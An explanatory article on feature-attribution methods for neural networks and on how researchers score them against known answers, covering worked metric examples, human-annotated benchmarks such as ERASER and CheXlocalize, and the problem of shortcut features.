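# Testing feature-attribution explanations against known answers, and what such tests can show

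## What does a feature attribution claim, and what would make it correct?

A trained neural network is a fixed mathematical function. It takes a list of numbers and returns one number, or one for each label it might assign. In an image classifier, the inputs are pixel values and the output might be the score for "dog". In a credit model, the inputs are values such as income, age and debts. A graph neural network takes a graph, such as a molecule with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges. The individual inputs are called features, and we write the network as f(x₁, …, xₙ).

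A feature attribution is a list of scores for a single prediction, one per feature, meant to show how much each feature mattered to the output. For an image, software usually draws the scores as a heat map over the pixels, called a saliency map. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, illustrate the use of these scores with a model that diagnoses flu. A doctor who sees that sneezing and headache counted towards the diagnosis, and that the absence of fatigue counted against it, can better decide whether to accept the diagnosis, but only if the scores are correct.

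### Seven ways of producing the scores

The simplest method is to compute the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes when one feature changes slightly and the others stay fixed. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, did this for image classifiers and took the gradient's absolute value as the importance of each pixel. They reasoned that the pixels with the largest gradients need to change least to affect the class score most.

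Input times gradient multiplies each gradient by the value of its feature. In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) write that its inventors first proposed it to make the maps sharper. They argue that the multiplication has a deeper justification, which the worked example below shows.

Integrated gradients is the work of Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. It needs a second input, the baseline, which stands for the features being absent: a black image, for instance, or a row of zeros. The calculation follows a straight line from the baseline x′ to the actual input x, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies that average by the distance the feature has moved:

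score of feature i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

The scores then add up exactly to f(x) − f(x′), the difference between the output at the input and at the baseline. This property is called completeness.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among the players. If all features start out absent and arrive one at a time, a feature's Shapley value is the change in the output when it arrives, averaged over every possible order of arrival. The number of orders grows so quickly with the number of features that in practice software approximates the average. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, the widely used version, which treats an absent feature as unknown and averages the output over the values that feature might have taken.

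LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, randomly switches on and off the words in a text or patches of similar pixels in an image. It records the network's output each time and fits a simple linear model to the results, giving more weight to the samples closest to the original input. The linear model's coefficients are the scores.

Occlusion covers part of the input and measures the change in the output. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) slid a grey square across photographs and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face made that probability drop sharply, and the network's top prediction became "tennis ball". For other inputs, the equivalent is to set one feature at a time to its baseline value.

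*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) applies only to convolutional networks, which slide small filters over a picture to produce grids of activations called feature maps. It weights each feature map of the last convolutional layer by the average gradient of the class score with respect to that map, adds the weighted maps together and discards the negative values. The resulting grid is coarse (14 by 14 for some well-known networks) and shows only evidence in favour of the class.

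### A function with nothing hidden

Take a function simple enough to leave nothing to discover:

f = 3a − 2b + 0c

Let a = 1, b = 2 and c = 5, with a baseline of zero for all three. The output is 3 − 4 + 0 = −1 at this input and 0 at the baseline.

The gradient consists of the coefficients, 3, −2 and 0. Input times gradient multiplies these by the inputs, 1, 2 and 5, and gives 3, −4 and 0. Integrated gradients gives the same result because a linear function has a constant gradient, so averaging it along the line changes nothing. For Shapley values, adding b lowers the output by 4 whichever features are already present, so its average over all orders is also −4. Lundberg and Lee show that, for a linear model with independent features, a feature's Shapley value is its weight times the difference between its value and its average in the data. With zero in place of the average, this also gives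 3, −4 and 0.

| Method | a | b | c | Sum of scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3 | −2 | 0 | 1 |
| Input times gradient | 3 | −4 | 0 | −1 |
| Integrated gradients | 3 | −4 | 0 | −1 |
| Shapley values | 3 | −4 | 0 | −1 |
| Occlusion, one feature at a time | 3 | −4 | 0 | −1 |

LIME would give the same result as the lower four rows if "off" meant setting a feature to zero and its fit could use any number of features. Grad-CAM doesn't apply here because the model has no convolutional layer. Ancona and colleagues proved that input times gradient, integrated gradients and occlusion give the same attributions for any linear model when the baseline is zero.

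By size, the gradient ranks a above b, while the other methods rank b above a. Both rankings are correct for f because they are based on different changes to the inputs. Raising a by one unit moves the output by 3, compared with 2 for b. Setting b back to zero moves the output by 4, compared with 3 for a.

Ancona and colleagues illustrate the difference with two investments. A linear model predicts total capital in ten years as 1.05 times the first investment plus 10 times the second, and the investor has put 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second. The investor needs the gradient to decide where to put the next dollar, and it is about ten times larger for the second investment. Explaining where the predicted total of 115,000 dollars comes from instead requires input times gradient, which attributes 105,000 to the first investment and 10,000 to the second.

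Both camps appeal to the linear case as the obvious one. Simonyan and colleagues find it "easy to see" that the size of the weight in a linear model defines the importance of a pixel, while Sundararajan and colleagues observe that practitioners regularly inspect the product of coefficient and value. The gradient needs no baseline, which removes one arbitrary choice, but it depends on units. If b is a mass in kilograms and someone records it in grams, its gradient shrinks a thousandfold, while the product of gradient and value stays at −4.

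The product also depends on the choice of baseline. Suppose the baseline is the average in the data, as in SHAP, and the average of b is 2. The score of b is then −2 × (2 − 2) = 0, so the feature that ranked first now scores zero, although neither the function nor the input has changed.

So "b is more important than a" is neither true nor false until someone specifies which change to the input they mean and what it is compared with. But c is unimportant whichever change we choose, because changing it never alters the output. Every method in the table scores it at zero, even though it has the largest value of the three. A network relies on a feature if changing that feature changes its output, so f relies on a and b but not on c. Whether the output changes can depend on the size of the change. Sundararajan and colleagues describe a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and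 then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, but setting x back to 0 would reduce the output from 1 to 0.

### Where the remaining methods part company

The methods in the table agree on linear functions but can disagree when features interact. One example is min(x₁, x₂), the smaller of two numbers, at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3 with a baseline of zero. Integrated gradients follows the straight line from the baseline, where x₁ is always the smaller, so it gives x₁ a score of 1 and x₂ a score of 0. Shapley values are computed by adding the features one at a time. Whichever feature is added last raises the output from 0 to 1, so averaging over the two orders gives each a score of 1/2. Sundararajan and colleagues, who work through this example, concede that preferring one result over the other seems "somewhat subjective".

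Both sets of scores satisfy completeness, so we can't use it to choose between them. It does rule out the plain gradient, whose scores in the linear example sum to 1 when the output changed by −1, but someone who wants rates of change has no reason to expect them to sum to any particular value. Formal requirements like this can exclude some methods, but methods that meet the same requirement can still disagree.

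Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude that asking which of two methods is correct is usually ill-posed. They illustrate this with the product x₁x₂ at (1, 1). Integrated gradients splits the credit equally when the baseline is (0, 0), but gives all of it to x₂ when the baseline is (1, 0). They recommend that researchers report their baseline and other assumptions alongside the scores. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, want more than disclosure. They object that many popular methods are algorithms designed without a formal problem statement, so the method itself defines the problem it solves. LIME is one of their examples, because its inventors never say which features it would be correct to highlight.

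That complaint holds in general, but it is a little unfair to LIME, which does minimise an explicit error, the gap between the network's outputs and those of the linear model fitted near the input. A small gap shows that the linear model imitates the network well on the samples LIME drew, but the list of features still depends on the choice of samples, what "off" means and how many features to keep. When such choices are disclosed, readers can see which question a method was meant to answer, but checking whether its answer is right on a large network requires a known answer to compare it with.

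### Why a trained network comes without an answer key

Training data contain only inputs and labels, so a photograph labeled "cabbage butterfly" comes with no information about which pixels should count. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs match the labels, and nobody specifies the rule the model uses to match them. Anyone can inspect the weights and compute the output for any input, but nobody can read off what matters as they could from the three coefficients of a linear model, because the gradient differs from one input to the next and the effect of one pixel depends on thousands of others.

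Fixing a definition does not fully solve the problem either. If importance means the change in output when a feature is set to zero, then occlusion is correct by definition, and testing it would be pointless. Removing something from a real photograph also requires putting something else in its place. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) points out that the replacement may introduce artefacts or produce an image unlike anything in the training data. The network's response then reflects both the loss of the feature and the strangeness of the image.

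In the butterfly photograph, integrated gradients marked pixels on the leaf as well as on the butterfly. A tester who had drawn a box around the butterfly would count the leaf pixels as errors, but the network may well have relied on the leaf if butterflies in its training pictures tend to sit on leaves. Sundararajan and colleagues report that none of the empirical tests they could think of could separate faults in the network from faults in the attribution method, or either of these from side effects of altering the image. They turned to axioms for this reason.

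### Ground truth, faithfulness and plausibility

The tester lacks ground truth, meaning the answer a correct explanation should give, known independently of the method under test. Independence matters because agreement between two attribution methods could simply reflect a shared assumption, like the one shared by four of the five rows in the table.

Faithfulness is agreement between an explanation and what the network in fact computes, while plausibility is agreement between an explanation and what people expect or find convincing. Sarpong and Commey credit the distinction to Jacovi and Goldberg, who complained that work on language models often confuses the two. Ancona and colleagues warn that people who judge saliency maps by eye will favour maps close to their own expectations, and may penalise a method that reflects the network more closely.

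An explanation can be implausible and still be faithful. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it reached 94% accuracy on posts held back from training. LIME's explanation of one prediction highlighted "Posting", "Host" and "Re", words with no bearing on either subject. But "Posting" occurs in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belong to the atheism class, so relying on it would help a classifier considerably. These counts make the explanation credible but don't prove it, because they describe the data rather than what this particular classifier learned.

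Ground truth can describe either the network (which features influence its output) or the data (which features bear on the label). Miró-Nicolau and colleagues insist on distinguishing the two. Removal tests try to do without ground truth. They delete the features that an explanation ranks highest and measure how much the output changes.

Researchers who want an answer key have found or built one in several ways. Some ask people to mark the part of an image or text that justifies the label. Others generate examples by a rule that fixes which features determine the label. Some plant a feature in the training data, such as a telltale word, so that the network comes to rely on it. Others skip training and set a network's weights by hand, so they know the rule it follows. Still others change the input and measure the effect. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, for example, remove the wings from an artificial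 bird and record how much the network's output changes.

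## How is an attribution scored against a known answer?

The known answer is usually a ground-truth mask, a list that marks each feature as relevant or not. Researchers use several formulas to compare an attribution with the mask, which can give very different scores for the same attribution.

Suppose an input has six features, of which the first three are relevant, and a method gives them these scores:

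0.8, 0.6, 0.1 | 1.0, 0, 0

The bar separates the relevant features from the irrelevant ones. The method found two relevant features, nearly missed the third, and gave its highest score to an irrelevant feature. In the formulas below, G is the set of relevant features, K is their number (here 3), aᵢ is the score of feature i, and gᵢ is 1 if feature i is relevant and 0 if not.

### Scoring the top of the list

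The pointing game looks only at the feature with the highest score:

hit = 1 if the highest-scoring feature is in G, otherwise 0

Feature 4 has the highest score in the example, so the result is a miss. Testers average the hits over many inputs.

Intersection over union (IoU) needs a yes-or-no selection, so the tester first applies a threshold and keeps the set S of features that score above it:

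IoU = |S ∩ G| / |S ∪ G|

Keeping the top three selects features 4, 1 and 2. Two of them are relevant, and S and G together contain four features, so the IoU is 2/4 = 0.50. A threshold of 0.9 would keep only feature 4 and give an IoU of 0, while a threshold of 0.05 would keep four features and give 0.75.

*ShapBPT* (Rashid, Amparore and colleagues, 2026) avoids choosing one threshold by reporting the highest IoU at any threshold and the area under the curve of IoU against the fraction of features kept. In the example, the highest IoU is 0.75. Averaging IoU over the six possible cut-offs, which roughly approximates the area, gives 0.43, but even a perfect ranking would score only 0.64, not 1. The drawback of the maximum is that finding the best threshold requires the answer key. Someone explaining an ordinary network has no key and must guess the threshold.

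Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, fix the cut-off at the size of the mask:

rank accuracy = |top K features ∩ G| / K

This gives 2/3, or 0.67. The IoU for the same three features is lower, at 0.50, but the two scores carry the same information, because the IoU of the top K features is always r/(2 − r), where r is the rank accuracy. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) uses rank accuracy to compare heat maps with regions that experts marked.

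### Scoring the sizes

The share of attribution inside the mask, which Arras and colleagues call mass accuracy, is

share = (sum of aᵢ over G) / (sum of all aᵢ)

In the example, the share is 1.5/2.5 = 0.60. A survey page by the German research centre DFKI describes sums of this kind as particularly common. The formula needs non-negative scores, and for colour images it needs one score per pixel instead of one each for red, green and blue. Arras and colleagues tried ten ways of combining the three colour scores and reported the best result for each attribution method. The share is undefined when every score in a map is zero. Grad-CAM produced some maps like this, and Arras and colleagues left them out of the analysis.

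Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, which tests explanations on networks with hand-set weights, adapt precision and recall to continuous scores. They first scale the attributions to lie between −1 and 1, and then compute:

soft precision P = Σ|aᵢgᵢ| / Σ|aᵢ|

soft recall R = Σ|aᵢgᵢ| / Σ|gᵢ|

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

When no score is negative, soft precision equals the share inside the mask, so it is again 0.60. Soft recall divides the relevant features' total score, 1.5, by the total they would have if each scored 1, which is 3. This gives 0.50. F1 combines soft precision and soft recall into a single score of 0.55.

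### Scoring the whole ranking

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is easiest to understand as a count of pairs:

AUROC = (pairs in which the relevant feature scores higher + half the tied pairs) / (all pairs of one relevant and one irrelevant feature)

The example has nine such pairs. Each relevant feature scores above features 5 and 6 but below feature 4, so six pairs are in the right order and the AUROC is 6/9, about 0.67. A value of 1 means every relevant feature outranks every irrelevant one, and random scores give 0.5 on average.

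Average precision goes down the ranking and, at each relevant feature, records the fraction of features so far that are relevant:

average precision = (1/K) × sum of these fractions

Feature 4 comes first, so the fractions at features 1, 2 and 3 are 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4. Their average is about 0.64. *WOMBAT* (Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues, 2026) computes AUROC and average precision for each molecule separately and then averages over the molecules.

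### Why the verdicts differ

The table compares the example with three altered versions. In the first, feature 4 scores 10 instead of 1. In the second, the scores are 1, 0.01, 0.01 | 0, 0, 0, so one relevant feature gets nearly all the attribution. In the third, the scores are 1, 1, 1 | 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, so the relevant features score only 0.01 higher than the others.

| Measure | Example | Feature 4 raised to 10 | Nearly all on feature 1 | Barely ahead |
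|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing game | miss | miss | hit | hit |
| Share inside mask, or soft precision | 0.60 | 0.13 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Soft recall | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.34 | 1.00 |
| F1 | 0.55 | 0.07 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| IoU of top three | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| AUROC | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Average precision | 0.64 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Raising feature 4's score to 10 doesn't change the order of the features, so the pointing game and the three measures at the bottom of the table stay the same. The share falls to 0.13 because feature 4 now makes up most of the sum. Soft recall falls even further because scaling the largest score back to 1 shrinks all the others tenfold. Arras and colleagues saw the same effect in their heat maps, where a few extreme pixels outside the mask affected mass accuracy much more than rank accuracy.

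The last column shows the opposite weakness. AUROC is perfect, but the map shows six nearly equal scores. Matuszek and colleagues caution that, in their own results, an AUROC of 1 guarantees that some threshold separates the relevant atoms from the rest, but does not measure the margin between them or whether the sizes of the scores mean anything. A user without the answer key may never find that threshold.

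Only soft recall and F1 penalise the map that puts nearly everything on feature 1. Whether they should depends on what the tester knows about the network. Zhang and colleagues designed theirs so that every relevant pixel counts equally, which makes an uneven spread inside the mask an error. Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, train their networks instead. They point out that a trained network might use only some of the relevant pixels, and an explanation showing only those would then be equally correct, so they include the share inside the mask among their measures. Arras and colleagues similarly object to IoU because it is highest when a map covers the whole object, even if the network needs only part of it.

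Every score in the table is zero or positive, so sign doesn't affect the results. If feature 2 scored −0.6 instead of 0.6, the soft measures would stay the same, since they use absolute values. AUROC would drop to 0.44 if the tester ranked the raw scores, but stay at 0.67 with absolute values. A tester who ignores sign can't tell evidence for a label from evidence against it, so Zhang and colleagues also compare positive scores with the features that raise the output and negative scores with those that lower it. DeepSHAP, a fast approximation of Shapley values for neural networks, reaches their pass mark of F1 = 0.5 when they ignore sign, but fails when they test positive and negative features separately.

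All of these measures also treat a pixel just outside the mask as no better than one in the far corner. Clark and colleagues add a measure based on the earth mover's distance, the least total cost of moving the attribution onto the mask, where cost is the amount moved times the distance:

score = 1 − (cost of moving the attribution onto the mask) / (largest distance between two pixels)

They scale the attribution and the mask to the same total first. A slightly blurred or shifted map then loses only a little.

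### When nothing in the input is relevant

If a network detects boron and a molecule contains none, the mask is empty. The pointing game then always gives a miss and the share of attribution inside the mask is always zero, while soft recall and AUROC require dividing by zero. Such inputs can be the majority, as in the benchmark from *B-XAIC Dataset* (Proszewska, Danel and Rymarczyk, 2025), where 97.8% of the 50,000 real molecules have no boron.

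Their solution is to check whether any atom stands out, since none should. They take the scores one quarter and three quarters of the way up the sorted list, Q1 and Q3, and count an atom as an outlier if its score lies outside the range

Q1 − 1.5 × (Q3 − Q1) to Q3 + 1.5 × (Q3 − Q1)

An attribution passes if it has no outliers. A method's score is the fraction of molecules for which its attribution passes. Matuszek and colleagues use the same test on molecules that lack the pattern their network detects.

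A method can do well on one kind of input and badly on the other. Proszewska and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a trained graph neural network that was highly accurate on most of their tasks. Averaged over the tasks, integrated gradients had an AUROC for atoms of 0.85 on molecules with a relevant part, but it passed the outlier test on only 39% of molecules without one. PGMExplainer, a method designed for graphs, had a lower AUROC of 0.76 but passed the test on 98%. Proszewska and colleagues report the two results separately because a high average can hide a failure on one kind of input.

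Passing this test shows little, though. Multiplying all the scores by the same number or adding a constant to them doesn't change the result, so the test doesn't measure their size. If the six scores in our example belonged to a molecule with nothing relevant, Q1 would be 0.025, Q3 would be 0.75, and the upper limit would be about 1.84. The attribution would pass even though its scores range from 0 to 1, while one with five zeros and a single 0.001 would fail.

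A method that gives every atom the same score always passes. Matuszek and colleagues found that GNNExplainer and PGExplainer, two more methods for graphs, mostly ranked atoms no better than chance when the pattern was present. When it was absent, GNNExplainer passed every time and PGExplainer failed on one molecule out of 140,000. Proszewska and colleagues call passing necessary but not sufficient. The factor of 1.5 is also a convention. Doubling it to 3 raises the pass rate of integrated gradients from 39% to 70%, although the order of the methods stays largely the same.

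An input without the pattern can still have a non-empty mask. In one task, Clark and colleagues put a T-shape near the top left of images in one class and an L-shape near the bottom right of images in the other. An empty top-left corner is as informative as an L in the opposite corner, so they mark both places as relevant in every image. By contrast, boron could be anywhere in a molecule, so its absence can't be tied to any particular atom.

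### What a map that ignores the network would score

A score is meaningful only when compared with what a tester could get without explaining anything. In the six-feature example, half the features are relevant, so giving every feature the same score would put 0.50 of the attribution inside the mask, and the method's 0.60 is not much better. Its average precision of 0.639 is slightly below the chance level of 0.645, which is the average over all possible orderings of the six features. Its AUROC of 0.67 is above the chance level of 0.5, but 7 of the 20 ways to distribute three relevant features over six ranks score at least as high.

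Luck matters less with thousands of pixels or many test inputs, but the share a constant map would get still depends on the size of the mask. In the molecule benchmark, the relevant part averages about 4% of the atoms for detecting boron and 64% for deciding whether a molecule has more than four rings. A share of 0.60 would be about fifteen times a constant map's share in the first task and slightly below it in the second.

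A tester needs to compare attribution methods with more than random scores, because a method can pick up structure in an image without using any information about the network. Clark and colleagues placed simple shapes on noisy backgrounds and scored sixteen attribution methods alongside four maps that ignore the network: random numbers, the image itself, and the output of two standard edge detectors, the Sobel and Laplace filters. Popular attribution methods often did not score significantly better than the random numbers or the edge detectors. If a method only ties with an edge detector, its score is not evidence that it reflects the network, although it still may, since the network could itself rely on edges.

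Tests on photographs also need a centre-weighted map as a baseline, since the subject is often in the middle. Arras and colleagues note that always pointing at the centre of the image does well in the pointing game. Their test images contain three to ten objects at random positions, and a question such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" determines which object is relevant. They also score each map against a second mask that covers all the objects. Integrated gradients put over 90% of its attribution on the objects, but only 71% on the relevant one.

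## Can human judgement supply the right answer?

The oldest answer keys are human markings, such as a box around an object, a radiologist's outline of diseased tissue, or the words an annotator underlined as evidence. Testers often reuse markings made for another purpose. DFKI lists nearly seventy papers from 2013 to 2024 that compare explanations with human annotations, beginning with Simonyan and colleagues.

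### Pointing at the object

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016) introduced the pointing game in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*. They used 4,952 photographs from PASCAL VOC 2007, which marks each object with a box, and 40,137 from COCO, which outlines objects in 80 categories. They computed a map for each category present in a photograph and found the map's highest point. They counted a hit if the point lay on an object of that category or within 15 pixels of one. The category came from the annotations, so the network's classification mistakes didn't affect the score.

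Always pointing at the centre of the image scored 69.5% on VOC and 27.7% on COCO. On GoogleNet, the gradient scored 79.3% and 42.6%. The paper's own method, contrastive excitation backprop, did best, with 85.1% and 53.8%. It traces a class score back through the network's positive connections and subtracts the map for "not this class". On another network, one established method scored 68.1% on VOC, slightly lower than always pointing at the centre.

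The same paper includes a second test, on about 50,000 ImageNet photographs. The tester draws a box around the high-scoring part of each map and compares it with the annotators' box. The method that won the pointing game had an error rate of 57.0%, compared with 41.6% for the gradient. The winning method usually highlights only the most distinctive part of an object, which is enough to point to the object but not to draw a box around it.

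Researchers still use the pointing game, and recent papers have found more problems with its scores. In the photographs used by *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), the target boxes are so large that a random pixel lands inside one 59% of the time. The paper therefore relies mainly on the share of attribution inside the object's exact outline. *Playing the network backward* (2026) examines how ties are scored. Quantus, a software library for scoring explanations, counts a hit if any of the highest-scoring pixels lies in the mask. LIME gives every pixel in a patch the same score, so hundreds or thousands can tie for first place, and only one needs to lie in the mask. Picking one of the tied pixels at random removes most of LIME's advantage. *READ* (2026) applies the game to video, using boxes around hands and objects in 300 clips. One method scores highest on pointing and overlap, and another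 on the share of attribution inside the boxes.

### Underlining the evidence

For text, the equivalent of an outline is a rationale, the words or sentences that an annotator marked as supporting the label. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) combined seven datasets with rationales in *ERASER*. The tasks include judging whether a film review is positive, checking a claim against a source, and deciding whether a medical trial found that a treatment had an effect. The smallest dataset has 2,000 film reviews, and the largest has about 945,000 pairs of short sentences.

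Annotators agreed fairly well with one another. On the six datasets where DeYoung and colleagues measured agreement, Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.62 to 0.85. A rationale can also be sufficient without being complete, which is a harder problem. Someone who has marked two sentences that show a film review is negative may not mark a third, and a method that highlights the third then loses points even though that sentence is also good evidence. DeYoung and colleagues therefore collected exhaustive markings for part of the test data.

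They also ran a removal test on the same networks, recording the drop in the predicted probability. They compared the gradient and LIME with attention weights, which a network computes to decide how much each word's internal representation contributes to the next step. The results for film reviews were:

| Ranking of words | Agreement with annotators | Average drop after deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 |
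| Gradient | 0.385 | 0.142 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 |
| Random | 0.259 | 0.058 |

Agreement here is the area under the precision–recall curve, which is closely related to average precision. The two columns give opposite rankings of the three real methods. Attention agreed best with people on five of the seven datasets, yet deleting its top words had the smallest effect of the three on all seven. On the other two datasets, LIME came first on both measures. These results show that agreement with people can't be assumed to reflect influence on the output. They don't prove that LIME was more faithful, because removal tests have faults of their own.

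### Outlining the disease

In 2022 Adriel Saporta, Pranav Rajpurkar and colleagues compared seven attribution methods with radiologists on chest X-rays. Two radiologists outlined ten conditions on 234 X-rays for validation and 668 for testing, according to Stanford AIMI's dataset page, *CheXlocalize*. Three other radiologists marked the test images separately, which gave the study a human score to compare with the methods' scores.

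Ridley reports in *Solving the 'black box'* that the study trained 30 networks for each combination of attribution method and network design. Grad-CAM came closest to the reference outlines, but every method did significantly worse than the second group of radiologists. The average overlap was 24% lower than theirs. The gap between Grad-CAM and the radiologists was widest for small or complex-shaped abnormalities. Grad-CAM did better when the network was more confident.

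Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) reused these markings in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, scoring 520 findings by the pointing game. Radiologists asked to mark the most representative point hit the reference outline 88.8% of the time. Grad-CAM hit it 57.5% of the time on a convolutional network and 38.1% on a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches.

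Such a gap alone doesn't show what went wrong in either study. Grad-CAM may have misidentified what the network relied on, or it may have correctly shown that the network relied on something other than the disease.

### The baseball bat

Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022) make this the central objection in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*. Their example is a network trained to detect baseball bats. A tester would expect it to rely on the bat, and would score its maps against the bat's outline. But bats usually appear in photographs with a hitter and a glove, and the network may have learned to recognise those instead. Four cases are then possible:

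| Network relies on | Map highlights | Map is faithful | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bat | Bat | yes | high |
| Bat | Hitter and glove | no | low |
| Hitter and glove | Hitter and glove | yes | low |
| Hitter and glove | Bat | no | high |

The problem is in the last two rows. The hitter and glove are a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but isn't what the task is about. Finding shortcuts is one of the main reasons for wanting an explanation, but here the map that hides the shortcut scores higher.

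A small calculation shows how thoroughly the score mixes the two questions. Suppose every map highlights either the bat or the hitter and glove. Let q be the fraction of photographs in which the network relies on the bat, and p the fraction in which the map is faithful, with the two independent of each other. Then

hit rate = qp + (1 − q)(1 − p)

The first term counts faithful maps that highlight the bat. The second counts unfaithful maps that highlight the bat when the network relied on the hitter and glove. Swapping p and q doesn't change the score, so it is 0.74 whether the network relies on the bat 90% of the time and the method is faithful 80% of the time, or 80% and 90%. If q is 0.3, a perfectly faithful method scores 0.30 and one that is wrong every time scores 0.70.

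Comparing several methods on the same network is safer, because q is then the same for all of them. Whenever q is above one half, the more faithful method gets the higher score. But the tester has to know that q is above one half, and p and q may not be independent. For example, a method that always highlighted the bat would get a perfect score, whatever the network relied on.

High accuracy doesn't show that a network uses the intended rationale. DFKI says the central assumption of these tests is that it does, and passes on a recommendation to score only predictions that are correct and confident. This excludes photographs on which the network was wrong or uncertain, but it doesn't rule out shortcuts, since a network that relies on the hitter and glove will be correct and confident on most photographs of bats.

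Kim and colleagues add that the usual tests are based on the assumption that one region matters, while tasks such as driving or reading medical images may require a network to combine several. They then built artificial images that let them control what a network relies on, an approach discussed in a later section.

The problem appears in the paper that introduced the pointing game. Its examples of typical failures include a map for "sink" that peaks on the faucet and a map for "skis" that peaks on the ski poles. The paper attributes both to the objects often appearing together, which is a good reason to suspect that the network had learned to rely on the faucet and the poles. Elsewhere in the paper, a map for "father" concentrates on the child. The paper treats this as a discovery about the classifier, which may rely on a child being present to identify a father, but the pointing game would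 have counted the map as a miss if the box had been drawn around the man.

Some recent work holds the attribution method fixed and uses human markings to judge the network. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) compares text classifiers with rationales to find oversimplified patterns, such as when an argument classifier has learned the vocabulary of particular topics. *Where Not to Learn* (2026) trains image classifiers so that their attributions fall on the object, then checks the result with the pointing game, among other measures. It cautions that a high score "does not establish causal reliance". In terms of the formula, these researchers need to trust p to learn about q.

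### Experts can err in both directions

Haufe and colleagues argue that human judgement can't be the sole test of an explanation, whether experts mark the inputs beforehand or rate the attribution maps afterwards. An expert may reject a correct explanation because the network relies on a real pattern in the data that nobody has noticed yet. This is a problem for using attributions in scientific discovery, since the most interesting findings would count as errors.

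Experts may also accept an incorrect explanation because it looks right. Haufe and colleagues cite studies in which the trust that explanations inspired did not correlate with how well the AI performed. They also warn that people may adjust their own judgement to fit incorrect explanations, which would bias any markings they make later.

Even a faithful explanation can mislead. In one of their examples, a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age. Normal blood pressure varies with age, so a network may use age to correct the reading. An attribution that highlights age would then describe the network accurately, but a doctor could wrongly conclude that age predicts the disease. A doctor who knows that age doesn't predict the disease might dismiss the explanation or the network.

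Adding annotators helps with carelessness and borderline cases, but they can all agree about the evidence for a label and still be wrong about what the network relies on. Annotators may also disagree. *Learning to Explain* (2026), which trains a model to produce word attributions, reports Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement that corrects for chance, as 0.84 for the film-review sentiment rationales it uses and 0.46 for the hate-speech ones. For sentiment and for a test of grammar, a language model wrote the rationales and two people checked a sample. Two people can probably agree on an existing rationale more easily than they can mark the same words independently.

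### What agreement with people does measure

Human markings are still useful, because finding out whether explanations match what people expect requires asking people. Agreement with those markings is a fair measure of plausibility, and *Towards Transparent AI* (2025), a survey of explanations for language models, presents ERASER as a way to measure it. DeYoung and colleagues claimed no more for that part of the benchmark. They wrote that agreement with people doesn't establish whether a model relied on the marked words, and they chose not to favour any one measure.

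The case for using human judgement is stronger when a system is supposed to point to evidence. ERASER also includes two-part systems, in which the first part selects passages and the second predicts the label from those passages alone. As long as the two parts are independent, the prediction can't depend on text outside those passages. If the passages are poor evidence, the system has failed at its job, and there is no need to decide whether the network or the explanation is at fault. One such system scored 0.81 for word-level agreement with annotators when checking claims, but only 0.13 when answering yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages.

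*Beyond Diagnosis* (2025) applies the same reasoning to models that handle both text and images. It asks them to name the grid square that contains a given abnormality on a chest X-ray and compares their answers with the Stanford outlines. This tests whether a model can find disease, so the outline is the right answer however the model reached its own.

Such a score can mislead when its name overstates what it measures. *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model that drafts radiology reports, computes heat maps from gradients and uses their hit rate on reference regions as a "fidelity score". The stated aim is to check whether the highlighted region falls on the area the model should have considered. The model may have considered a different area, so "plausibility score" would be more accurate.

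Plausible maps might still be useful if they helped readers catch mistakes. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, three radiologists read 912 scans, first without Grad-CAM and then with it, and their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%. But they had already read the scans once, which could account for some of the improvement.

Chapagai and colleagues tested whether a plausible map indicates a correct prediction. They trained two networks on X-rays from one American hospital and evaluated them there, at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. They measured plausibility by how strongly the attribution concentrated on the chest, corrected for the chest's share of the image. For the convolutional network at the original hospital, this measure separated correct findings from false alarms with an AUROC of 0.484, no better than chance, while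 the network's confidence reached 0.646. In Hanoi, plausibility did better, at 0.618, but still worse than confidence, at 0.685. Adding plausibility to a confidence-based error detector calibrated at the original hospital never raised the AUROC by more than 0.011.

A map can concentrate on the chest and still miss the diseased area, so a stricter measure might do better. But Chapagai and colleagues explain the result this way: a confident false alarm comes from strong apparent evidence of disease, and that evidence lies in the chest, just as it does when the patient is ill.

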